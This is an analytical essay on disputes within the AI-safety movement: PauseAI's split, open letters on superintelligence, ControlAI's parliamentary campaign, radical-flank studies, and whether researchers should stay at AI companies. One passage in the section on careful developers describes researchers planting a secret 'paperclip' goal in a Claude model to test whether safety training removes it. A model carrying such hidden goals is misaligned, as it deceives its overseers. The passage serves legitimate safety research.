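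The principle was more than an excuse for the split. PauseAI's code of conduct has protesters pledge to avoid verbal as well as physical aggression. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (April 2026) covered the questions that protest groups faced after an attack on Sam Altman. During an earlier internal dispute at Stop AI, another group, a co-founder reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said that it had removed him in 2025 and had always been nonviolent. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the attacks on Altman and his home, and said that the group opposed personal attacks because they were unethical, whether or not they would help its cause.

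Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in them. In a post that June, she wrote that people at the companies reject this criticism because they are doing wrong, so "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique". As a LessWrong reader summarised her case for confrontation, the world is in an emergency and people can easily ignore polite criticism, whereas an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. Naming people also brings in donations and recruits.

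One of the people Elmore named was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic after writing that technology built by such companies had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. In an interview, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she defended calling him a "sellout" and said that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Carlsmith had explained his reasons at length. The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for them, but after reading Elmore's comment wondered whether that had been too forgiving. Her criticism therefore made at least one person reconsider, although that person was an observer and not someone at an AI company.

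In October, after the split, Elmore appeared again on Liron Shapira's programme, *Doom Debates*. Shapira reports in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that Elmore stressed that her organisation's full name was PauseAI US and other countries had their own PauseAIs. She also said that congressional offices had become far more receptive to her volunteers in the days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. That is good news for her cause but doesn't show whether personal criticism had helped, since the resignation changed the mood for everyone. The programme linked to an essay in which Elmore rejects the idea that rival groups in a movement should simply get along.

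### What the two sides' supporters said

Shapira volunteers for PauseAI US and mostly supports Elmore, but he thinks she sometimes judges people without explaining enough to persuade a neutral reader. In his view, many of her judgments follow from premises her critics share. If superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon, people who help build it are doing something very bad. Another LessWrong user answered that this makes the action bad, but whether the person is bad depends on what they know and whether they have deceived themselves.

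Other people described their dealings with Elmore. One had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they thought the whole organisation endorsed her hostility. An AI safety worker said that she had compared him to a defender of slavery after he attended a conference with many LessWrong users. Their quarrel was partly about a post in which he seemed to praise AI companies. He said it was a joke, but Elmore and another reader had taken it literally. Her misreading was understandable, but the post was weak evidence for such a severe judgment.

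Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. He added that he wasn't endorsing every reason in the email. He isn't neutral, because Elmore has publicly accused him of damaging the cause's reputation.

Some readers who disliked Elmore's posts still opposed the break. They pointed out that prominent rationalists and effective altruists have done things the public would find much more off-putting than rude posts, and they didn't want the movement to expel nonviolent people for harshness. Others thought a confrontational group might make a moderate one look more reasonable, which scholars call the radical flank effect. If that happens, separate names would probably help, because the moderate group wouldn't have to answer for the other's posts.

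Much of the argument was about Elmore's suggestion that people who build dangerous AI might one day face something like the Nuremberg trials. One critic said this was indirectly calling for state violence. Habryka strongly disagreed, arguing that societies use trials instead of violence. He wanted courts to apply existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. Opponents replied that the name "Nuremberg" suggests retroactive laws and executions, and that people who expect punishment whatever they do have little reason to change sides. Habryka's proposal is much easier to defend than the Nuremberg comparison. Campaigners who want engineers to resign should say clearly that resigning would count in the engineers' favour.

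### Why people need to judge character

Ngo called it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence. He argued that people can't cooperate ethically unless they can assess one another's character. Actions are also some of the best evidence of character, so it is hard to discuss actions while banning all mention of character.

This is a good objection to PauseAI's rule as written. If a company has broken three promises, someone deciding whether to rely on a fourth has to ask whether its leaders are trustworthy. A list of past actions matters largely because it helps answer that question. PauseAI also lists honesty and a refusal to sugarcoat its message among its values, and a rule against calling someone untrustworthy could conflict with both.

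But a campaign doesn't have to say everything its members are entitled to think. One LessWrong user compared the rule to advice from marriage counsellors, who find that couples seldom recover once one partner insists that the other has a bad character. The comparison works for people PauseAI hopes to persuade, but it is weaker for those it expects to have to restrain by law, since a treaty would bind them whether or not they felt insulted.

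Another user proposed that organisations state observations and leave verdicts to individuals. PauseAI could say that OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman, and that he was still chief executive after it tried. A member could add, "I don't trust Sam Altman." An organisation can check the observation, but it can't speak for the private judgments of thousands of members, many of whom will repeat whatever it says as the party line. The organisation could also survey its members and publish how many distrust him.

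This is the most useful proposal to come out of the dispute, though it has gaps. Organisations imply a verdict when they choose which observations to publish, and founders find it hard to speak only as individuals. According to one commenter, Elmore had said that her personal attacks represented PauseAI US because "the founder is the startup". Leaders could say in each post whether they are speaking for the organisation, but journalists and potential recruits would often ignore the difference. The heads of small organisations therefore have less freedom than their members to give personal verdicts.

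### Whether funders caused the split

One LessWrong commenter blamed funders for part of PauseAI's caution. They said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. PauseAI had supposedly been told that this was why it couldn't get money, and had become afraid of upsetting large donors and their allies. Others thought donors disliked PauseAI because of PauseAI US, which would give it a practical reason to leave.

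PauseAI needed money. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years and expected to run out in October 2026, but Fournes then reported that a large donation should keep it going for two more months. He also said that a good reputation was very important to PauseAI, and that prominent figures such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio kept some distance from it to protect a middle position. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that a lack of money can give campaign groups a "scarcity mindset" that stops them from acting ambitiously.

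None of this shows that funders demanded the split. PauseAI's rule against verbal aggression fits its stated reasons well, and an organisation can act on principle and also hope that donors will approve. The fund could settle part of the question by publishing its definition of a call for violence and any reasons it gave PauseAI for a refusal. Elmore complained that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win, but she said that PauseAI US had several other donors and was doing well for a young organisation.

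### When to stop being charitable

Charity in argument means reading someone's words in the most reasonable way they allow, and assuming the person is honest unless there is good evidence otherwise. It would have helped with the conference-goer's joke, because a single message would have been enough to ask what he meant. Charity also protects critics, whose clumsy sentences are easy to mistake for malice.

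It is fairly safe to read even a liar's argument charitably, because the argument may still be sound and you can check it yourself. Charity about motives, promises and private facts is riskier, because a deceiver benefits when you assume good faith. Ngo took this risk in trusting Altman's argument for faster progress.

Judging each excuse separately can hide a pattern of dishonesty. Suppose that one organisation in ten is dishonest, and that a dishonest one is four times as likely as an honest one to break a promise and offer a plausible excuse. After one such episode, the chance that the organisation is dishonest rises from 10% to about 31%. If the episodes are independent, it rises to 64% after a second and 88% after a third. Someone who charitably forgets the earlier excuses will stay at about 31%, however many promises the organisation breaks.

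Critics do better to ask an ally for things that don't depend on trust, such as a document, a date or a commitment that outsiders can check. Such a request is less insulting than an accusation, and honest people can usually comply. It also helps when two parties contradict each other. In the Nonlinear dispute, for example, giving either side the full benefit of the doubt meant assuming that the other was lying or badly mistaken.

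## One public message or several

Most politicians and voters learn about these communities from an open letter, a lobbyist, a book or a protest rather than from LessWrong threads, and have to guess how many people agree with the message. Campaigners therefore argue about whether to settle on one message that nearly everyone worried about AI can support, or to let the public see that they want different things.

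### Two open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

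So many people could agree with the sentence because it doesn't recommend any particular action. It suited both people who hoped to build superintelligence carefully and people who wanted nobody to build it. Some outsiders were suspicious of it. The Los Angeles Times headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) continued with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful.

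The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is much more specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including about 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

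Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, says he personally invited the head of every US frontier AI company to sign, and none did. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign.

The 2025 statement is still vague about what it would prohibit. An OpenAI employee who declined to sign it pointed out that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. The employee also feared that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answered that experts and legislators can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban.

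Legislators have since tried to define superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a British bill that defines it by its power to make human authorities ineffective and so seriously damage national security. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes an American bill covering AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Tegmark was right that the statement didn't need a definition first, but the two definitions could cover different systems, and some people who signed the statement may dislike both.

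### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025) argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the second statement had usefully separated two groups that the first had combined. As he describes them, the race-safely camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to get there first. The don't-race camp thinks the race will end in extinction, tyranny or loss of control. He says the race-safely camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the don't-race camp tends to favour binding standards like those for new medicines. Tegmark belongs to the don't-race camp, and people in the race-safely camp might not accept his description of them.

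One LessWrong reader said the 2023 statement had held together a "conflationary alliance", in which people seem united because they use the same words for opposed plans. This is a serious problem if one member thinks another's plan will kill everyone. For example, a minister who hears that all the experts are worried may fund a careful national AI project that horrifies half of them.

Raemon, of the LessWrong team, agreed that the distinction was real but worried that naming two sides would make it harder for people to leave either one. The title adds to this problem by asking readers which side they are on. Raemon also wanted to separate people who never want superintelligence from those who would accept it once it was safe. Others replied that both groups would recommend the same thing today, so they could postpone that argument.

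One reader proposed a third camp of people who are so unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe that they want to support both efforts. Another reader called this group "fake", claiming that almost everyone who professes the view really supports racing. But a participant in the same discussion held a very similar view. This person expected the campaign against racing to fail, so they worked on making the racers' AI less deadly, but they also helped the campaign in case it succeeded.

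Another reader had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the 2025 one if it had asked only for scientific consensus. The reader objected to requiring public support, because people had once opposed seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine. Counting signatures groups this reader with the company heads, although they disagree about the main point.

The heads of the companies have shifted their positions a little too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow the improvement of their most powerful models. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed and promised independent evaluators the same access as OpenAI's employees. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this was no substitute for a ban, because a slower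 route to superintelligence still leads to it. Tegmark's division is still useful on whether to prohibit superintelligence, but it is a poor guide to who will support outside inspections.

### Signing if others sign

Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would sign the 2025 statement if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues also did, with each person choosing the number. This is an assurance contract, which one critic of Yudkowsky's essay on cooperation had suggested for donors.

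Suppose eight people at a company would like to sign. Three will sign if at least two colleagues join them, three want at least five colleagues, and two want at least ten. If they all wait for other names to appear, nobody signs. An organiser who knows their conditions can look for the largest group in which every condition holds. Here that group is the first six people, who would each have five colleagues with them, so the organiser can publish six names at once. The last two are left out because even if all eight signed, they would each have only seven colleagues with them.

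The arrangement is fragile. If one of the three who wanted five colleagues drops out, the other two have only four and drop out as well, leaving three names.

People who make such an offer must also trust the organiser to keep it secret, and Tegmark was campaigning for the statement. The OpenAI employee who opposed the statement said that no colleague should fear signing it and that, as far as the employee knew, nobody had suffered for backing an earlier AI safety bill. A reader replied that people might fear a future management more than the present one. An assurance contract ensures that they don't sign alone, but it can't protect them from a future management. A neutral organiser could still publish the number of conditional offers without names, which would show employees whether their colleagues privately agreed with them.

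### Quiet advice and open campaigning

For years, most people who worked on AI policy preferred to advise officials and companies privately. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Officials can drop a policy they adopted on expert advice when their bosses change, because few voters will notice.

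In 2024 Richard Ngo made a different argument against the inside approach. AI safety groups raise large sums, recruit talented people, seek influence over officials and companies, and sometimes keep their plans private. Many also want rules that would let people like them decide which models are safe to release. Each step may be sensible, but together they look to outsiders like a bid for power, which people tend to resist. Ngo didn't accuse anyone of wanting power for its own sake, and he thought some of these steps might be worth the resistance. He wanted safety groups to do more to earn public legitimacy, and to help competent decision-makers whatever their opinions about AI.

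Habryka objected that his organisation and MIRI did not share a power base with Open Philanthropy and the groups around it. He said he had even tried, within what he considered reasonable bounds, to get the EA community to shut down or disappear. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian assuring an atheist that Baptists are completely different. The differences matter a great deal to churchgoers, but the atheist sees churches that often want the same laws.

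Open campaigning answers the part of Ngo's argument about secrecy, but a treaty that lets governments decide who may build advanced AI would still concentrate power. Ngo counted MIRI's public proposals among the strongest examples of this.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, says he thinks the quiet groups misjudged politicians. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation, and some advised it to raise current issues instead. In his view, most politicians had no fixed objection to the idea of superintelligence because nobody had told them about it. ControlAI therefore sent them cold emails, explained the danger in person and asked for their public support. By February 2026, it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had agreed to support its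 campaign.

By 5 May, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the UK's devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work, and roughly half of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, compared with 87 for a 2011 campaign for an EU referendum and about 45 for a recent climate campaign.

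In September, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little progress because bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

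These results refute the claim that politicians can't listen to talk of extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that the campaign will change policy. The success rate of one in two leaves out everyone who ignored the email, and lawmakers who think the subject is silly are probably the most likely to ignore it. One critic on LessWrong said that briefings and signatures prove little, and wanted to see lawmakers make AI takeover one of their main issues. The critic was also unimpressed by two debates in the House of Lords, because the Lords debates several subjects every working day. lgonza and the co-author also note that between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

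ControlAI's open campaign also used the vague 2023 statement. ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a text that begins by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ControlAI could cite them only because the 2023 statement was mild enough for them to sign. It seems best to have a broad statement about the danger and then let each group argue openly for its own remedy.

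The main danger for quiet groups is that they will hide what they think, and ministers can't respond to a worry they haven't heard. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that governments aren't using known safety measures, so advocacy should come before more research. It also describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed in the risk of extinction but co-signed a document that mentioned no risk at all. A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong thought that some groups stress AI-made bioweapons because it sounds more respectable than AI takeover, even when takeover worries them more. The commenter thought the resulting policies address the wrong danger.

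Caution can still be reasonable. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff thought campaigners paid too much attention to widening the range of acceptable ideas and too little to the risk of "poisoning the well". An adviser who gets one meeting with a minister might do better to ask for independent testing than for a world treaty. The adviser can do this honestly, as long as they will explain the larger worry if the minister asks.

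### Calls for a broader movement

In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The publication Transformer blamed the small turnout on the movement's narrow appeal. In a 2025 survey it cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, while jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked fairly high.

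Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass some law about AI and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants campaigners to approach people who are worried about their children or a nearby data centre, and to take "side roads" to the main subject.

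Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that a movement for every complaint about AI would soon demand things that attract supporters but don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as a halt to new data centres. He thinks it might also waste the two advantages that AI safety already has, credible experts and the public's general support for regulation. A former climate activist raised a similar worry about allies who object to data centres' use of water, because he thought many of them misunderstood the facts.

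Leicht's worry seems strongest when campaigners adopt complaints they don't believe in. A coalition can instead agree on a demand and let its members keep their own reasons. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, along with ControlAI and PauseAI. A teachers' union can want people to stay in charge of AI without believing in superintelligence. But if such a coalition later wins a law on jobs alone, its members may disagree about whether that is enough.

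### Reviewing an ally's book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) took the strongest version of the argument to the public and reached the New York Times bestseller list. It argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and it calls for an international ban. Several of its most detailed critics also thought AI might cause a catastrophe, so the book is a good test case for whether allies should disagree in public.

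Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made it easy to see what he accepted and what he didn't in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience. He also said that the book had not persuaded him of its thesis, that it ignored important counterarguments, and that readers should probably skip the last part. He would still happily recommend it.

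Other reviews made the disagreement more prominent. Will MacAskill, who also takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, was disappointed that the authors had not updated their case in light of recent progress in AI or answered their older critics. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (Asterisk, 2025), thought the argument depended on AI improving itself very rapidly, which the book barely discussed. Scott Alexander, who was much more sympathetic, disliked the book's story about how an AI might take over because it relied on a sudden technical advance that seemed unnecessary.

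Some of the book's supporters thought such reviews let the public dismiss a warning that the reviewers largely shared. A busy reader may remember only that even people who worry about AI found the book weak. Nobody knows how many readers the reviews put off.

But allies' criticism of the book also had a benefit. In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, published a long attack on the book's argument. A reader on the EA Forum found the book's overall case fairly convincing but agreed that the book had not presented it very well, citing the mixed reviews on the forum. The reader asked Mechanize to answer the best version of the case, drawing on several texts. If every ally had praised the book, a successful attack on it would have looked like a successful attack on all of them.

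Silence would also have misled the public about what the field believes. The median leader in the 2026 summit survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%, which is alarming but far from the certainty in the book's title. Someone who heard only the title and later found the survey might stop trusting both. Allies should therefore publish their disagreements, but say in the first paragraph how much of the warning they accept, because many readers won't read further.

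### How radical groups affect moderate ones

The radical flank effect can help a movement's moderates or harm them. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that a radical group may draw attention to an issue and help everyone, or may disgrace the whole movement, particularly if it turns violent. She gave Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, as an example of a group that helped. The public disliked the protests, but she credits them with making home insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won some policy changes.

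In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the other group's tactics ranged from peaceful to destructive. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Giving the other group radical aims did not have this effect.

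The field study *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller change in the same direction. It used surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's week of protests on the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a UN climate summit took place the same month, so the protests may not explain the whole rise.

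Other studies examine the effects on the protesters themselves or on the movement as a whole. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which extreme actions, such as blocking roads and vandalism, reduced support for the movement because observers identified less with the protesters. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) used a survey that was under way when a riot broke out in Barcelona. Support for the anti-austerity movement 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot began.

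Both sets of findings can be true, since a radical group can lose support while making a more moderate group look reasonable. The moderate group gains only if people can tell the two apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments had just read a description of each group, but most people know very little about the groups that campaign on AI. Many would struggle to distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, let alone from PauseAI US, which PauseAI disowned in September 2026.

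Violence is the worst case, because a group can suffer for something it neither planned nor wanted. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters found that the arrested man had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Words can also cause trouble. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

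None of these studies tested protests about AI, and they measured opinions, not laws. They give moderate groups a reason not to panic about another group's sit-in, but they don't justify encouraging one in the hope of looking sensible by comparison. A moderate group can protect itself fairly easily by using a distinct name and publishing its own rules on tactics.

### Relations with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics could be the AI-risk community's most natural allies, but the two groups have often been hostile to each other. In March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the AI industry published a reply. They thought the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. They too wanted regulation,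 mainly to make companies disclose what they build and take responsibility for its effects.

The extinction statement two months later made the quarrel worse. On the EA Forum, one member complained of constant hostility from ethicists on Twitter and wanted the AI safety side to fight back, perhaps in court. Another doubted that people who enjoy such insults would be useful allies, and recommended ignoring them. Ignoring them seems wiser, because answering a few angry accounts gives the many quieter researchers in AI ethics the impression that the two fields are enemies.

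Researchers have tested the factual part of this dispute. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that public concern is a fixed quantity. It provides little evidence about grants or parliamentary time, where one project can easily displace another.

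Ethicists also object to who gets to speak. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for AI safety video creators, told Transformer that nobody can design a solution for people who have no voice in it. Transformer adds that content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by deepfakes are among those the AI safety community represents least. Adding their complaints to a petition they had no part in writing would do little to change this.

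Cooperation is easiest on measures that serve both groups. Independent testing, whistleblower protection and legal liability would help with both biased hiring systems and dangerous frontier models. Neither group has to agree that the other's problem is more urgent to support these measures. They would still disagree about a ban on superintelligence, since some ethicists think supporting one means accepting company advertising as science.

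### How opponents describe the movement

Opponents of regulation often treat everyone who worries about AI as one bloc. The Free Press Journal reports that in September 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called effective altruism the ideology behind the AI safety movement and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans. He also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried. Separately, Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax. Sankar's charge closely matches the reaction Ngo had predicted two years earlier, and it doesn't depend on how carefully Habryka distinguishes his organisation from Open Philanthropy.

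Appearing united makes that accusation easier to make, since a single message repeated by groups with the same donors looks like one faction's project. Visible disagreement is a fairly good answer to it, as are allies who owe nothing to effective altruism. A list that includes both Bannon and the teachers' union is hard to attribute to an effective-altruist plot.

Disagreement gives opponents a different argument. Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", and so no standard argument to answer. They have a point, because a movement whose members switched arguments whenever one failed would be impossible to refute. But scientists who accept climate change don't share a single text either, and critics can still examine each argument separately.

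A commenter on Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* doubted that so many different people could agree on one safety plan, or that they should when so much is uncertain. Groups could still make their differences easier to follow if each stated which claims it shares with the others, such as that superintelligence might cause human extinction, and which are its own, such as that governments should ban it. A minister who later met a rival group would then be less likely to feel that somebody had lied.

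## Staying in AI companies or leaving them

Many people who fear that AI will cause human extinction work for the companies that build it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is going wrong by leaving it, which he called exit, or by objecting from within, which he called voice.

Hirschman saw that exit can strengthen voice or weaken it. Managers pay more attention to someone who might leave, but the people who care most about quality, and who would have been the best at complaining, often leave first. He also noticed that leaving is sometimes only partly possible. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people who went to the public one. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic will likewise have to live with whatever Anthropic builds, so the choice is often whether to object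 from inside the company or from outside it.

### One person's comparison

Suppose a researcher cares only about reducing the risk from AI. Staying is better than leaving if

*p* × *V* > *S* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the researcher changes an important decision, and *V* is how much good the change would do. *S* is the harm from the extra speed the researcher adds compared with a replacement. If the company would quickly hire someone just as good, *S* is close to zero, which is why people who stay often say leaving would achieve nothing.

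*L* is the harm of making the company look more legitimate. Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", meaning that a company full of worried experts makes the problem look manageable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

In an example with invented numbers, a safety researcher who stays at an AI company for one year has a 2% chance of stopping a reckless release. Stopping it would be worth 100 units, so the expected benefit of staying is 2 units. The researcher's work also speeds up AI enough to do 5 units of harm, but a replacement would do 90% of that, so staying adds only 0.5. Lending the company legitimacy adds another 0.5. The expected benefit is then twice the harm, and staying would be better than leaving as long as the chance of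 stopping the release was above 1%.

The result depends mostly on *p*. The harm from speed is at most 5 units, even if nobody would replace the researcher, but a sincere person could put *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, which makes staying worth anything from 0.1 to 10 units. The value of *p* is also the hardest number to check, and the one a well-paid employee would most like to be high. Someone who can't name a decision they changed last year should probably use a low figure.

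Staying usually looks worse for a person whose whole job is making models more capable. If *p* is 0.2% and the work does 20 units of harm, 90% of which a replacement would do anyway, staying does 0.2 units of expected good and adds 2 units of harm, before counting legitimacy.

The comparison leaves out what the researcher would do after leaving. In the first example, staying beats leaving by 1 unit, so a job elsewhere that did 3 units of good would make leaving the better choice. A public resignation may also do some good by drawing attention to the danger.

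### When many people decide together

Suppose that fifty researchers each have the numbers in the first example, and each correctly works out that quitting alone would do more harm than good. But the company can find only twenty replacements who are 90% as good, and the other thirty would be 30% as good. If all fifty left, the slowdown would prevent 20 × 0.5 = 10 units of harm from the twenty better replacements and 30 × 3.5 = 105 from the thirty worse ones. The company's loss of legitimacy would prevent another 25, for a total of 140.

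If all fifty stay, the total value is less than fifty times 2 units, because they all hope to stop the same release. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so staying is worth about 64 units. The group should leave, although each member was right to stay if the others stayed.

Researchers might do better still by threatening to leave together. A company that could lose fifty researchers at once may agree to slow down, which would matter more than stopping one release. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023 when most of them threatened to leave, though they used it to restore Sam Altman as chief executive. An assurance contract could help researchers make such a threat without anyone having to go first.

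The figure of 140 units also depends on no rival taking advantage. If the fifty departures let a more reckless company take the lead, they could do harm. Companies use the same replacement argument about themselves. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes a June 2026 blog post in which Anthropic said that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

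### The case for a careful developer

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. The AI-risk community mostly welcomed the new company. Jaan Tallinn, one of the community's main donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and 80,000 Hours recommended jobs there.

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need the most capable models to work on. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an early example from 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, wanted to give a version of the company's Claude model a secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether ordinary safety training would remove it. Researchers can't easily do this to somebody else's model. A successful company can also show competitors that careful methods are affordable, and governments are more likely to believe it when it says that AI is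 dangerous.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) is the fullest defence of an individual's decision to work at Anthropic. Carlsmith thinks that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He nevertheless judges that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He expects it to study frightening behaviour in its models, publish safety research, support regulation and perhaps a pause, and "freak out" publicly at the right time. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that one should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

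Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to work at an AI company depends on whether the company does harm overall. He thinks someone can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work does enough to counter the harm. He took a job at Anthropic helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he thought he could do this better there than anywhere else.

He also acknowledged several drawbacks. Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent, so the whole field could end up sharing its mistakes. Readers might also take his move as an endorsement. To protect his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he could publish his views on AI without its approval, except on his own work there. He said he would see being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave. He was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic to do the right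 thing when doing so would cripple its business.

Readers pressed Carlsmith about taking shares in Anthropic, since safety decisions could lower their value. He kept them for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their own judgement, and that friends, status and the wish not to upset colleagues influenced it much more. Another reader thought a shareholder might be more persuasive in internal arguments, because they would lose money too. That may be right, but outsiders who know that someone owns shares still can't see whether they win those arguments.

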